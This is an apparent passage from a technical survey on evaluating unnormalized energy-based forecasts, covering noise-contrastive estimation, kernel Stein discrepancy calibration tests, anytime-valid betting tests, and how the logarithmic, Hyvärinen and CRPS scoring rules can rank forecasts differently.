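In 2010, Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed treating the constant as one more number to fit. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models* (2018) sums up their method, noise-contrastive estimation, as "learning by comparison". The forecaster publishes her energy function E and a number c, which she claims is log Z. Her stated density is then q(x) = exp(−E(x) − c). The checker mixes real outcomes with an equal number of draws from a noise distribution whose density n is known. If q is right, the probability that an item x from the mixture is real is

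q(x) / (q(x) + n(x)).

The checker grades this probability with the logarithmic score for yes-or-no questions, though any other strictly proper rule for them would also work. The expected penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals p(x)/(p(x) + n(x)), where p is the true density. This requires q(x) = p(x) wherever the noise density n(x) is positive. Since p integrates to one, q does too without the checker imposing it, and c must be log Z.

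Take three outcomes with weights 2, 1 and 1, and suppose these weights are correct, so that Z is 4. The noise gives each outcome a probability of one third. The table shows how the expected penalty changes if the forecaster misstates Z:

| Stated Z | Logarithmic score using the stated Z | Noise-contrastive test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.69 | +0.057 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | +0.69 | +0.057 |

Understating Z pays under the plain logarithmic score but not under the test.

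The test can also detect wrong weights on separated peaks. Suppose the noise in the two-peak example comes from an equal mixture of the same two normal distributions. The forecaster's excess is then about 0.10 nats, however far apart the peaks are. About 33 real outcomes and as many noise draws are enough to detect her error by the standard used earlier.

One limitation is that E and c are scored together, so if the energy function E is wrong, the value of c with the lowest penalty is generally not that function's log Z.

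### Dependence on the noise

The result depends on the noise distribution. Suppose the checker draws noise only from around the left peak. The forecaster can then keep her equal weights and understate Z by a factor of 1.8. Her stated density now gives each peak 90 percent, which is correct for the left peak but nine times too high for the right, and the total is 180 percent. This barely affects her score, because noise never lands on the right, so everyone can tell that items found there are real.

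In high dimensions, even noise that covers every region may be too easy to recognize. Suppose the data have 100 independent variables with variance 1, and the noise has the same means but variance 4. A forecaster who understates log Z by 10 inflates her density by a factor of 22,000, but only about one noise draw in 30,000 looks enough like real data to raise her penalty noticeably. *Variational Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (2018) notes that the choice of noise matters especially in high dimensions, although the method finds the right answer with unlimited data.

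*The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) finds that matching the noise distribution to the data is not generally optimal, and neither is using equal numbers of noise and data samples. According to *Optimizing the Noise in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), the best noise seems to spread more widely when the normalizing constant is also unknown. A checker facing a dishonest forecaster has another reason to spread the noise, because the forecaster can exploit any region the noise misses.

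A forecast that depends on an input, such as today's weather, has a different normalizing constant for every input. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes how SigLIP, a system that matches images with captions, avoids this by modeling images and captions jointly. The joint model has only one constant, Z, and a single trained number represents −log Z.

### Classifying noise levels

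OuYang and colleagues combined classification with scoring across noise levels. Their model has an energy function and an adjustable constant for every noise level. In training, the model receives a noisy outcome and uses the stated densities to compute the probability that it came from each of several levels. The diffusive classification loss is the logarithmic score of these probabilities. Each level in effect serves as the noise distribution for the others.

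The classification loss is not enough by itself, because multiplying the stated densities at all levels by the same function of the outcome leaves every answer unchanged. OuYang and colleagues therefore add denoising score matching, which fixes the shape of each density, and prove that only the true densities minimize the combined loss. The spacing of the levels also matters. As two levels move closer together, the classification loss approaches a comparison of how fast the log densities change over time, which does not depend on the weights.

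The loss recovers relative weights better than it recovers Z. The adjustable constants aid training, but adding the same number to all of them does not change the loss, so Z can be determined only if the density of at least one level is known. The density of a diffusion model's noisiest level is nearly known, and OuYang and colleagues point out that such knowledge can be built in.

OuYang and colleagues estimated the free-energy difference of a small peptide between water and vacuum, which is essentially a difference between two values of log Z. The reference value was 29.43. An existing method gave 27.30, and adding the classification loss gave 29.02, both with an uncertainty of about 0.4. On mixtures of 40 normal peaks in 128 dimensions, the classification loss fell from 384 to 4.4, but samples became somewhat less accurate, with a measure of their distance from the truth rising from 2.0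 to 3.5. The fall in the loss is weak evidence because only one of the models was trained to reduce it. OuYang and colleagues have not yet tried the method on large tasks such as image modeling.

### Learning and bounding log Z

Another approach makes the forecaster pay for understating Z by adding a term to the logarithmic score. Because log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive u, any stated constant c satisfies

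log Z ≤ c + Z e^(−c) − 1,

with equality only when c = log Z. The checker charges E(x) plus the right-hand side. With the weights 2, 1 and 1, stating a Z of 2 costs the forecaster an extra 0.31 nats, and stating 8 costs an extra 0.19. Unlike the noise-contrastive test, this rule makes the true log Z the best value of c even if the energy function is wrong.

*Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-Normalising the Likelihood* uses this idea with a single trained constant. In *Joint Learning of Energy-based Models and their Partition Function*, Sander, Roulet and colleagues (2025) train a second network to predict log Z for each input, including inputs not seen in training. They tested it on tasks with very many possible outputs, such as ranking a list of labels. They prove that the method matches maximum likelihood if both networks can represent any continuous function.

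The formula still contains Z. Sander and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling from a simple reference distribution. The estimate is right on average, but if the draws miss a region with most of the weight, the estimate will usually be far too low and the score will not penalize the forecaster.

A checker can still get a lower bound on Z from estimates that tend to be too low. In annealed importance sampling, each run starts with a draw from an easy-to-sample distribution, moves through intermediate distributions, and multiplies the ratios of successive weights. The average of these products over all possible runs is exactly Z, and none of them is negative, so a single estimate has at most a 50 percent chance of exceeding 2Z. The chance that seven independent estimates all exceed 2Z is below 1 percent. Half the smallest of the seven is therefore a lower bound on Z with 99 percent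 confidence, even if the runs were too short.

A forecaster gains by understating Z, so the checker needs a lower bound on Z to catch a cheat. If the bound exceeds the stated value, the stated value is too low. A value that passes this test could still be too low, because the runs may have missed a region. In *Bounds all around*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2021) train energy functions with upper and lower bounds on the log density. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) proposed getting an upper bound on Z by running annealed importance sampling backward from an exact sample of the model. A checker does not have such a sample, but real outcomes would serve if the forecast were correct. If the upper bound computed from those outcomes falls below the lower bound, the checker has strong evidence that the forecast is wrong.

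Bounding Z in both directions is much easier when the forecast stays close to a normalized one. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* starts from an ordinary language model and multiplies the probability of each text by exp(−E). Z is then the average of exp(−E) over texts that the language model generates. If E always lies between −1 and 1, 10,000 generated texts are enough to estimate Z with a standard error of at most 1.2 percent of Z, however long the texts are. The paper used estimates of this kind to compare its models with ordinary ones by log loss, and its models did better on two large data sets. Limiting E in this way gives a forecaster almost all the benefits of the logarithmic score, but she has to start with a model whose probabilities already sum to one.

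## Whether calibration can be tested without the constant

A scoring rule can show that one forecaster does better than another on the same occasions, but an average penalty alone cannot show that either is calibrated, because it includes the unknown entropy. A checker judging a single forecaster needs a statistical test, in which the checker assumes that the forecasts are right and rejects this assumption if the outcomes would then be too surprising. The level of a test is the probability of rejecting a forecaster who is right, usually 5 percent, and its power is the probability of rejecting one who is wrong.

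### The probability integral transform

For real-valued outcomes, the standard check is the probability integral transform. It replaces each outcome x with F(x), the forecast probability of a value no higher than x. If the forecasts are probabilistically calibrated, the transformed outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. Overconfident forecasts make the histogram high at both ends, because too many outcomes land in the tails. Forecasts that are too wide make it high in the middle.

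F(x) is the share of the area under the forecast density that lies to the left of x. For the weight exp(−x⁴), the area to the left of 1 is 1.751 and the total is 1.813, so F(1) is 0.966. An energy function provides neither area. With many variables, checking calibration requires the cumulative probability of each variable given the earlier ones, which takes new integrals for each variable. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests* (Liu, Lee and Jordan, 2016) describes this as a general problem with traditional tests, which need either likelihoods or cumulative probabilities.

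### Stein's identity

Stein's identity gives the checker averages that must be zero if the forecast is right, and computing them does not require Z. Let q be a smooth forecast density with log-density gradient g, and let f be any smooth function for which f(x)q(x) vanishes at both ends of the line. If outcomes follow q, then

E[g(x)f(x) + f′(x)] = 0.

The proof starts from g = q′/q, which makes the expression in brackets equal to (fq)′/q. Its average under q is the integral of (fq)′, which is the difference between the values of fq at the two ends.

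For the weight exp(−x⁴), the gradient of the log weight is −4x³. Choosing f(x) = x gives E[1 − 4x⁴] = 0, so the average of x⁴ must be 1/4. Choosing f(x) = x³ gives E[3x² − 4x⁶] = 0. For the family exp(−θx⁴), this second identity becomes E[3x² − 4θx⁶] = 0, and the score matching estimate is the value of θ that makes it hold in the sample.

If the outcomes follow another density p, the average of gf + f′ equals the average of (g − g_p)f, where g_p is the gradient of log p. Any error in the gradient makes this average nonzero for some f, but not necessarily for every f. With f = 1, the identity for exp(−x⁴) requires only that x³ average zero, which is true of every symmetric distribution with a finite average of |x|³. Liu and colleagues point out that an earlier test used only f = 1 and could fail to detect a wrong model even with unlimited data.

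### The kernel Stein discrepancy

The kernel Stein discrepancy searches a large family of functions f for the biggest violation of Stein's identity. Liu and colleagues and Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton (2016), in *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit*, proposed tests based on it independently in the same year. The checker chooses a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two outcomes are, such as exp(−(x − x′)²/2). The kernel defines a family of smooth functions, and for this family the search has an explicit answer. The square of the largest violation is the average, over independent pairs of outcomes, of

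u(x, x′) = g(x)g(x′)k + g(x)∂k/∂x′ + g(x′)∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′.

This average also equals the average of (g − g_p)(x) k(x, x′) (g − g_p)(x′), so the discrepancy is a smoothed version of the Fisher divergence. The formula for u uses second derivatives of the kernel but only first derivatives of the log density, so the checker avoids the Laplacian of the log density, which makes the Hyvärinen score slow to compute for large models. The fine ripple that lets a forecaster cut her Hyvärinen penalty has little effect here, because the kernel averages the ripple's slopes over many periods.

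For a standard normal forecast and the kernel above, the formula simplifies to

u(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2) × (1 + xx′ − 2(x − x′)²).

The average of u over the three pairs of outcomes from −1, 0 and 1 is −0.77. For the outcomes 2, 2.5 and 3, the average is 4.98. The forecast's gradient points strongly toward zero at 2, 2.5 and 3, which is hard to reconcile with outcomes that cluster around those values.

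If the forecast is right, the average has an expected value of zero, but its spread around zero has no simple formula, so Liu and colleagues use a bootstrap to decide how large an average should lead to rejection. The bootstrap gives the observed outcomes random weights many times and recomputes the statistic each time. The checker rejects the forecast if fewer than 5 percent of the recomputed values exceed the actual one. This holds the chance of rejecting a correct forecast to 5 percent only in large samples. Under their conditions, the chance of rejecting any given wrong forecast approaches one as the data grow. The conditions can fail when the outcomes have heavy tails, for example when they follow a Cauchy distribution and the forecast is normal.

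*Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Stein Sampling in R* (2026) presents software for these tests and applies it to two fitted mixtures, with 2 and 10 components. On 4,400 held-out observations, the test rejected both, with p-values of 0.0001 and 0.0022. A related test in the same package locates the region where a model fits worst, which was the right tail for the 2-component mixture and a region on the left for the 10-component one.

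For discrete outcomes, ratios of probabilities replace gradients. Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2023), in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*, test models of sequences whose lengths vary, such as texts. The neighbors of a sequence are those that result from inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol. In one version, the quantity that must average zero is

Σ (f(y) − f(x)) × p(y)/(p(x) + p(y)),

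where the sum runs over the neighbors y of the actual sequence x. For each pair of neighbors, the contribution when x occurs cancels the contribution when y occurs. Baum and colleagues tried editing only the last symbol, which is enough to connect all sequences, but the resulting test had little power because it ignored most of each sequence. They give one reason to prefer such tests to comparing samples. If a model is wrong only about what follows one particular history, a checker would have to draw many samples to find enough with that history.

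### Testing a forecaster who changes her forecast

These tests check one distribution against many outcomes, but a weather forecaster issues a different distribution every day, and each gets only one outcome. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (Glaser, Widmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to this case. It tests for auto-calibration, which requires outcomes to follow each distribution the forecaster issues.

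Statisticians already had tests of conditional goodness of fit, which check whether an outcome Y follows the distribution that a model predicts from an input Z, for every value of Z. Glaser and colleagues observed that calibration is a special case in which the input is the forecast distribution itself and the model returns it unchanged. They could therefore adapt a kernel Stein test that Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf had published in 2020.

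Let Pᵢ be the forecast on occasion i and yᵢ the outcome. For each pair of occasions, the checker computes

K(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) × u(yᵢ, yⱼ).

Here u is the formula above, with the gradient at yᵢ taken from Pᵢ and the gradient at yⱼ from Pⱼ. The test statistic is the average of u over all pairs. If the forecaster is calibrated, the statistic has expected value zero by Stein's identity.

The factor K measures how similar the two forecasts are. It lets the checker pool forecasts that are nearly alike, which is necessary because the same forecast may never occur twice. Without K, errors in one kind of forecast could cancel opposite errors in another.

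Measuring the similarity of two unnormalized forecasts is itself a problem. The Fisher divergence compares gradients without Z, but it averages over outcomes from one of the two forecasts, which the checker would have to sample. Glaser and colleagues average instead over a fixed base distribution that is easy to sample, such as a standard normal:

D(P, Q) = average of |g_P(z) − g_Q(z)|² over draws z from the base, and K(P, Q) = exp(−D(P, Q)/2σ²).

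The checker chooses the width σ. For two normal forecasts with variance 1 and means 1 and 3, the gradients differ by 2 everywhere, so D is 4. For two normal forecasts with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, the gradients differ by 0.75z and D is 0.56.

The whole test takes four steps:

1. Collect n forecasts and their outcomes.
2. Draw m points from the base distribution and compute K for every pair of forecasts.
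3. Average K × u over all pairs.
4. Recompute this average with random weights, 500 times in their experiments, and reject if the actual value is above the 95th percentile.

With 200 forecasts and 10 base points, the checker evaluates 2,200 gradients, 11 for each forecast. The rest is arithmetic on the 19,900 pairs of forecasts. If outcomes lie in a bounded region that the base distribution covers, the theory guarantees that, with enough data, the test can detect any miscalibration that meets mild smoothness conditions.

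Glaser and colleagues also prove that if a forecaster is calibrated in this sense, the regions to which she assigns 90 percent probability contain the outcome at least 90 percent of the time. This matters to scientists who use simulations to estimate physical parameters, because overconfident estimates can lead them to overlook credible alternative hypotheses.

### What the experiments found

Glaser and colleagues compared their test with an older one by Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah, which checks the actual outcomes against outcomes drawn from the forecasts. They simulated 100 data sets for each setting and used a significance level of 5 percent.

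The new test rejected calibrated forecasters no more than about 5 percent of the time, apart from sampling noise. That noise is considerable, since a rate estimated from 100 data sets has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points when the true rate is 5 percent.

The experiments also included two kinds of miscalibrated forecaster. One predicted a variance of up to 11 where the true variance was 1. The older test detected this error more often in small samples, but the new test rejected calibration nearly every time once it had 256 outcomes. The other forecaster left out a slight curve in how the mean depended on the input, and the two tests had very similar power to detect this error.

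This comparison favored the older test because all the forecasts were normal distributions, for which that test could compute its averages exactly. For unnormalized forecasts, it has to estimate the averages by running a Markov chain for each one. When Glaser and colleagues used two draws from an untuned chain, the draws were biased and the older test no longer kept to its 5 percent level. An honest forecaster could then fail because of the checker's poor sampling. The new test avoids this risk, but the experiments give little evidence about its power for the complicated energy functions that motivate it, because every forecast tested had a single peak and a known constant.

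### Betting against the model

All the tests so far require the checker to fix the number of outcomes in advance. If a checker runs a fresh 5 percent test every month, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a 46 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. Adding data after a borderline result causes a similar problem.

A checker who wants to look at the data continually can bet against the forecaster instead. The checker starts with one dollar and places bets that would be fair if the forecasts were right. If they are right, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 percent, by Ville's inequality. Rejecting the forecasts when the money reaches 20 dollars is therefore a valid test, however often the checker looks.

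Suppose a forecaster says 70 percent every day, and a checker suspects that the chance of rain is only 50 percent. The checker bets all their money each day at odds that multiply it by 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 if it rains and by 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 if it stays dry. If the forecast is right, the average multiplier is 1. If the suspicion is right, the logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.087 a day, which is the forecaster's excess logarithmic score. Since ln 20 is about 3, the money takes roughly 34 days to grow twentyfold at that rate. Each day's multiplier is an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the forecast is right. Forré and Brenner (2026) explain in *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* that this ratio of probabilities is the best possible bet when the suspicion is exactly right.

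For an unnormalized model, the checker cannot compute the ratio because its denominator contains Z. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, bet on Stein's identity instead. When a new outcome arrives, the checker averages u over its pairings with all earlier outcomes. If the model is right, this average has an expected value of zero, so a bet on it is fair. Wealth is multiplied by

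1 + λ × payoff,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money at stake. The checker sets λ from earlier payoffs, betting more if they have been positive and nothing if they have averaged below zero.

The payoff must never fall below −1, or the checker could end up in debt and the guarantee would fail. But u can be very negative. For each earlier outcome x, Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas derive a limit on how negative u can be when x is paired with any new outcome, and they divide by the average limit. For a standard normal forecast and the kernel they use, this limit is |x|(1 + |x|) + 3, or 9 for an earlier outcome of 2. They derive similar limits for several other models, including restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of energy-based network. The method requires gradients that grow at most linearly with the outcome. For a large neural network, a checker may only be able to prove a very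 loose limit, and dividing by it makes every bet smaller.

If the model is wrong in a way that the discrepancy detects, wealth eventually grows exponentially. Let a be the long-run average payoff and b the average of its square. One of the betting rules guarantees a growth rate of at least a²/(2(a + b)) per outcome in the long run. If a and b are both 0.1, this rate is 0.025, and at that rate 1 dollar grows to 20 dollars in about 120 outcomes.

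In simulations, the model was a standard normal distribution and the true mean was between 0.4 and 0.5. The ordinary kernel Stein test rejected the model less than half the time with 20 outcomes and every time with 400. The sequential test, which doesn't require choosing a sample size beforehand, often rejected the model within 150 outcomes and always did so eventually.

### Besag–Clifford e-values

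Dombowsky, Engelhardt and Ramdas (2026), in *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing*, keep the ratio of probabilities and use simulation to replace the missing constant. Let w be the forecaster's weights and r the density of a rival model, which may also lack its constant. The checker computes T = r/w for the actual outcome x and for M simulated outcomes y₁, …, y_M. The e-value is

(M + 1) T(x) / (T(x) + T(y₁) + … + T(y_M)).

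Any unknown constant multiplies the numerator and denominator of the e-value equally, so it cancels. If the forecast is right and the outcomes are exchangeable, meaning that nothing distinguishes the actual one from the simulated ones, each of the M + 1 outcomes has the same expected share of the total. The e-value then averages 1.

The difficulty is producing exchangeable outcomes from an energy function. If a Markov chain starts at the actual outcome, that outcome is not exchangeable with the ones the chain produces, because it is the starting point. Besag and Clifford solved this in 1989 by running the chain backward from the actual outcome for J steps to a hidden starting point, then running M separate chains forward from there for J steps each. If the forecast is right, the actual outcome is statistically equivalent to the end of another forward chain from the same hidden point. For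 the Metropolis method, running the chain backward is the same as running it forward.

The limit on false rejections holds for any M and J, even if the chains are far too short to explore the distribution. Short chains reduce the test's power, because they end near the actual outcome and give similar values of T. Dombowsky and colleagues calculate the loss for a simple chain whose successive states have a correlation of 0.8, with a rival that differs from the forecast only in its mean. With very many draws, the logarithm of wealth grows 64 percent more slowly than under the exact ratio if the chain takes one step in each direction, and 11 percent more slowly if it takes five.

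The number of draws, M, also matters because the e-value cannot exceed M + 1. The checker can also average e-values from several hidden starting points, which keeps the test valid and does not reduce its expected growth rate. For a stream of independent outcomes, the checker multiplies the successive e-values and rejects when the product reaches 20.

| Test | Needed from the model | What the checker simulates | Limit on false rejections |
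|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel Stein | Gradients at the outcomes | Random weights | Approximate, one look |
| Glaser and colleagues | Gradients at the outcomes and base points | Base points and random weights | Approximate, one look |
| Sequential kernel Stein | Gradients and a proven limit on payoffs | Nothing | Holds at every look |
| Besag–Clifford | Energy differences | Markov chains from every outcome | Holds at every look |

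Forré and Brenner use the same ratio when both models are available only as simulators. Independent draws from the forecaster's model then replace the Markov chains. This would suit a forecaster who publishes a sampler instead of an energy function.

### Wrong weights on separated regions

The main objection to gradient-based tests is that they have little power to detect wrong weights on separated regions, because the gradients are still almost right wherever outcomes fall. *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2023) proves this for two normal peaks. As the peaks move apart, the power of the kernel Stein test falls to its significance level, so it rejects a forecaster with the wrong weights no more often than one with the right weights.

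Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that their test shares this weakness. In the earlier example, the peaks are at −5 and 5, the true weights are 90 and 10 percent, and the forecast gives each peak 50 percent. With a standard normal base distribution, D between the two densities is about 3, because the base puts many points in the gap, where the densities' gradients differ. K can therefore distinguish the wrong forecast from the right one, but the statistic compares forecasts with reality only at the outcomes, and almost none of these fall in the gap.

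The 2023 paper proposes perturbing the outcomes before testing them. The checker moves them with random jumps that would leave the forecast distribution unchanged. In the two-peak example, the checker could propose jumps of 9 units to the left or right and accept or reject them by the Metropolis rule. If the forecast is right, as many outcomes jump from left to right as from right to left, and both peaks keep their shape. If the true weights are 90 percent on the left and 10 percent on the right, nine times as many outcomes jump right as left. Those that jump right tend to land slightly short of 5, which lowers the average of the right-hand peak to about 4.6. The error in the weights has become an error in location, which is easy to detect from gradients. However, the checker must know roughly where the peaks are to choose useful jumps.

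Besag–Clifford e-values compare energies instead of gradients, but they also depend on jumps between the peaks. If the rival model has the correct weights and the chains cross freely, the e-value is about 1.8 for an outcome on the left and 0.2 for one on the right. Log wealth then grows by an average of 0.37 per outcome, and the checker rejects after roughly eight outcomes. If the chains never cross, every simulated outcome stays in the same peak as the actual one, so all the values of T are about equal, the e-value is always close to 1, and the checker learns nothing.

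Another possible remedy uses a random process that starts at the base distribution and gradually turns into the forecast. Glaser and colleagues show that a smoothed version of their kernel compares how two such processes begin, while a kernel based on samples compares where they end. Comparing the processes partway through might keep some of the sensitivity of samples while limiting computation. It is an open question whether this gives a valid kernel.

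### Failing to reject is not certification

A miscalibrated forecaster can pass one of these tests if the test lacks power. In simulations by Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, a wrong model passed the ordinary test more than half the time when there were only 20 outcomes.

Betting tests need the same caution. Dombowsky and colleagues modeled the velocities of galaxies in the Shapley Supercluster with 5 components and with 25. They fitted both models by score matching on half of the 4,215 galaxies and tested them on the other half. Wealth bet against the 5-component model shrank steadily, and they conclude that the data decisively favor that model. This is good evidence that the 25-component model is not an improvement, but it does not show that the simpler model is calibrated, because a bettor who relies on a bad rival model loses money even against a wrong forecast.

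To certify a forecaster, the checker has to start by assuming that the forecast is wrong. In *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, Liu and Gandy (2026) assume that it differs from the truth by at least a stated margin, and they pass the forecaster only if there is strong evidence that the difference is smaller. She therefore fails if there is too little data.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance of a flood each year, and 50 years pass without one. An ordinary test would not reject her forecast, but it would not reject a forecast of 0.1 percent either. Certifying at the 5 percent level that the true chance is below 2 percent would require 149 years without a flood. Even if the true chance is 1 percent, the probability of such a record is only 22 percent.

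Liu and Gandy measure the margin either with the kernel Stein discrepancy or with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares samples. The two-peak forecaster has a kernel Stein discrepancy close to zero, so with enough data she would pass that test for all but the tiniest margins, despite her wrong weights. The maximum mean discrepancy can detect the error, but only if the checker can draw samples from the peaks in the correct proportions.

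## Whether the rules agree on who forecasts better

A checker who cannot certify a forecaster can still compare her with another forecaster on the same occasions. But a proper rule guarantees only that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. When both forecasts are wrong, two proper rules can rank them differently, no matter how much data the checker collects.

### A reversal worked by hand

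Suppose an outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Forecaster A reports the correct mean but a standard deviation of 2. Forecaster B reports the correct standard deviation but a mean of 0.78.

For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the logarithmic excess is log σ + (1 + μ²)/(2σ²) − ½, and the Hyvärinen excess is ((σ² − 1)² + μ²)/(2σ⁴). *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) gives the Hyvärinen excess on a doubled scale.

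| Rule | Excess of A | Excess of B | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.318 | 0.304 | B |
| Hyvärinen | 0.281 | 0.304 | A |
| CRPS | 0.092 | 0.167 | A |

If both forecasters had the right standard deviation and differed only in their means, all three rules would favor the one whose mean is closer to zero. The rules disagree here because A and B make different kinds of error, and each rule differs in how heavily it penalizes a forecast that is too wide relative to one with the wrong mean.

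*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) concludes that when no forecaster is perfect, deciding definitively which is better requires some further measure of quality. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) cites a 2007 empirical comparison in which Bickel found that the quadratic, spherical and logarithmic rules ranked the same forecasts differently. But the rules often agree, as they did for the Pacific Northwest temperature forecasts.

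### Vague and overconfident forecasts

The rules differ most in how they score forecasts that are too narrow or too wide. The next table keeps the same true distribution and gives the excess for forecasts with the right mean and various standard deviations.

| Reported standard deviation | Logarithmic | Hyvärinen | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.2 | 4,900 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 4.5 | 0.046 |
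| 2 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 0.49 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 6.41 | 0.50 | 233 |

As the forecast gets wider, its logarithmic and CRPS excesses grow without limit, but its Hyvärinen excess never exceeds 0.5. This is because an almost flat forecast has a Hyvärinen penalty close to zero on every outcome, while an honest forecaster expects a penalty of −0.5 here.

The Hyvärinen score can therefore rank a nearly flat forecast above one that is nearly right. A forecast with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.7 has a logarithmic excess of only 0.16, far below the 6.41 of the nearly flat forecast with standard deviation 1,000. But its Hyvärinen excess is 0.54, which is worse than that of the nearly flat forecast. The same happens to a forecast with the right standard deviation if its mean is off by more than 1.

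For a normal forecast, the log-Sobolev constant is half the variance, so the bound on the logarithmic excess weakens as the forecast widens. With a standard deviation of 1,000, a Hyvärinen excess of 0.5 guarantees only that the logarithmic excess is below 500,000.

### Comparing models with improper priors

Treating vague forecasts mildly is an advantage when the vagueness comes from a statistical convention. Bayesian statisticians compare two models by their Bayes factor, the ratio of the probability densities that the models assigned to the data. Its logarithm is the difference between the models' logarithmic penalties. If a model has an unknown parameter, the statistician must choose a prior distribution for it, and the Bayes factor can depend heavily on that choice.

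Suppose outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 under one model, and normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1 under a second. If the prior for θ has a standard deviation of 1,000, the second model's forecast of the first outcome has almost exactly the same standard deviation. When the first model is true, this forecast has a logarithmic excess of 6.4 nats. Raising the prior standard deviation to a million increases the excess to 13.3 nats, and widening the prior further can make the second model look arbitrarily bad.

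Many statisticians would prefer a flat prior, to express ignorance about θ. Such a prior is improper (it integrates to infinity), so its height is arbitrary. Doubling the height doubles the Bayes factor in favor of the second model. The height cancels under a homogeneous rule, so Dawid and Musio use the Hyvärinen score to compare models with improper priors.

The result depends on whether the checker scores all the data at once or one outcome at a time. In the example, scoring n outcomes jointly selects the second model whenever n times the squared sample mean exceeds 2. If the first model is true, this happens with probability 16 percent for every n, so more data doesn't reduce the risk of choosing the wrong model. For models with the same known variance, the joint score gives the same ranking as the Akaike information criterion, a standard method with the same defect.

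The alternative is to score each outcome against a forecast based on the earlier ones and add up the penalties. If the first model is true, its expected lead grows like ½ log n, and if the second is true, its lead grows like ½θ²n. The method is therefore consistent, meaning that the chance of choosing the true model approaches one as the data accumulate. These growth rates match those of the logarithmic score with proper priors. The logarithmic score gives the same total penalty whether the outcomes are scored jointly or one at a time.

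Consistency fails when a simpler model is slightly wrong about the mean, the error fades over time, and the squared errors add up slowly enough compared with log n. The Hyvärinen score then selects the simpler model. Dawid and Musio also describe the argument for models with unknown variance as indicative rather than fully rigorous. In *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*, Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017) later proved consistency under strong regularity assumptions for models that are not nested, meaning neither is a special case of the other. For nested models, such as the two in the example, they offer qualitative insights.

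### Asymmetric penalties

The table of standard deviations also shows that when one forecast halves the true spread and another doubles it, the CRPS favors the one that is too narrow, while the other two rules favor the one that is too wide. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) proves that the CRPS and the energy score favor the narrower of two such forecasts for every shape of distribution.

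Under the CRPS, a forecast with double the true standard deviation has exactly twice the excess of a forecast with half the true standard deviation. The proof starts with a forecast whose standard deviation is 2 when the true one is 1. Swapping the forecast and the truth leaves the excess unchanged, and the standard deviations are then 1 for the forecast and 2 for the truth. Measuring outcomes in units twice as large turns these into ½ and 1, and halves the excess.

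The logarithmic score usually favors the wider forecast instead, including for normal, exponential and Laplace distributions. However, it scores the two equally for the Cauchy distribution and favors the narrower one for the inverse gamma distribution. Buchweitz and colleagues did not study the Hyvärinen score, but for normal distributions it favors the wider forecast much more strongly than the logarithmic score does. Its penalty for halving the standard deviation is 16 times its penalty for doubling it, compared with about 2.5 times under the logarithmic score.

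The choice of rule changed the rankings when Buchweitz and colleagues compared ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in US states between April 2020 and March 2023. The four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the CRPS. The four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under the CRPS, and one of them rose from sixth to second. A combined forecast from many teams came first under both rules. The forecasters had submitted only quantiles, so the logarithmic ranking also depends on how Buchweitz and colleagues filled in the tails when they converted the quantiles to densities.

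They found the same tendency in a retail sales competition and in 30 climate models' simulations of summer temperature extremes. They first corrected each climate model's mean at every location. Where a model's spread was too wide by some factor, they then made it too narrow by the same factor, which lowered the average CRPS excess for all 30 models. Where the spread was too narrow, they made it too wide, which lowered the average logarithmic excess for all 30.

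### Hedging when conditions may change

Brier wanted a rule that would stop forecasters from hedging. Buchweitz and colleagues argue that a forecaster can still gain by hedging under a proper rule if conditions may change after she has studied the data.

Suppose past outcomes were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the standard deviation is now equally likely to be ½ or 2. The forecaster may report only a normal distribution. If she reports the old standard deviation of 1, her expected logarithmic excess is 0.56 nats. The best report under both the logarithmic and Hyvärinen scores is 1.46, which reduces the logarithmic excess to 0.38. Under the CRPS, the best report is 1.15. The direction of hedging can also depend on the score. For exponential distributions, Buchweitz and colleagues show that hedging widens the forecast under the CRPS and narrows it under the quadratic score.

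This is consistent with propriety, because a forecaster who expects the standard deviation to be ½ or 2 does not believe in a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Her belief is an equal mixture of two normal distributions, and reporting that mixture would give her a better expected score than any single normal distribution. She hedges because she can't report the mixture. In the setting Buchweitz and colleagues study, the forecaster does not know how likely each change is, so she could not write the mixture down. Forecasters who must choose from a limited family of models are in a similar position, and the choice of scoring rule then affects what they report.

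### Units and outcome variables

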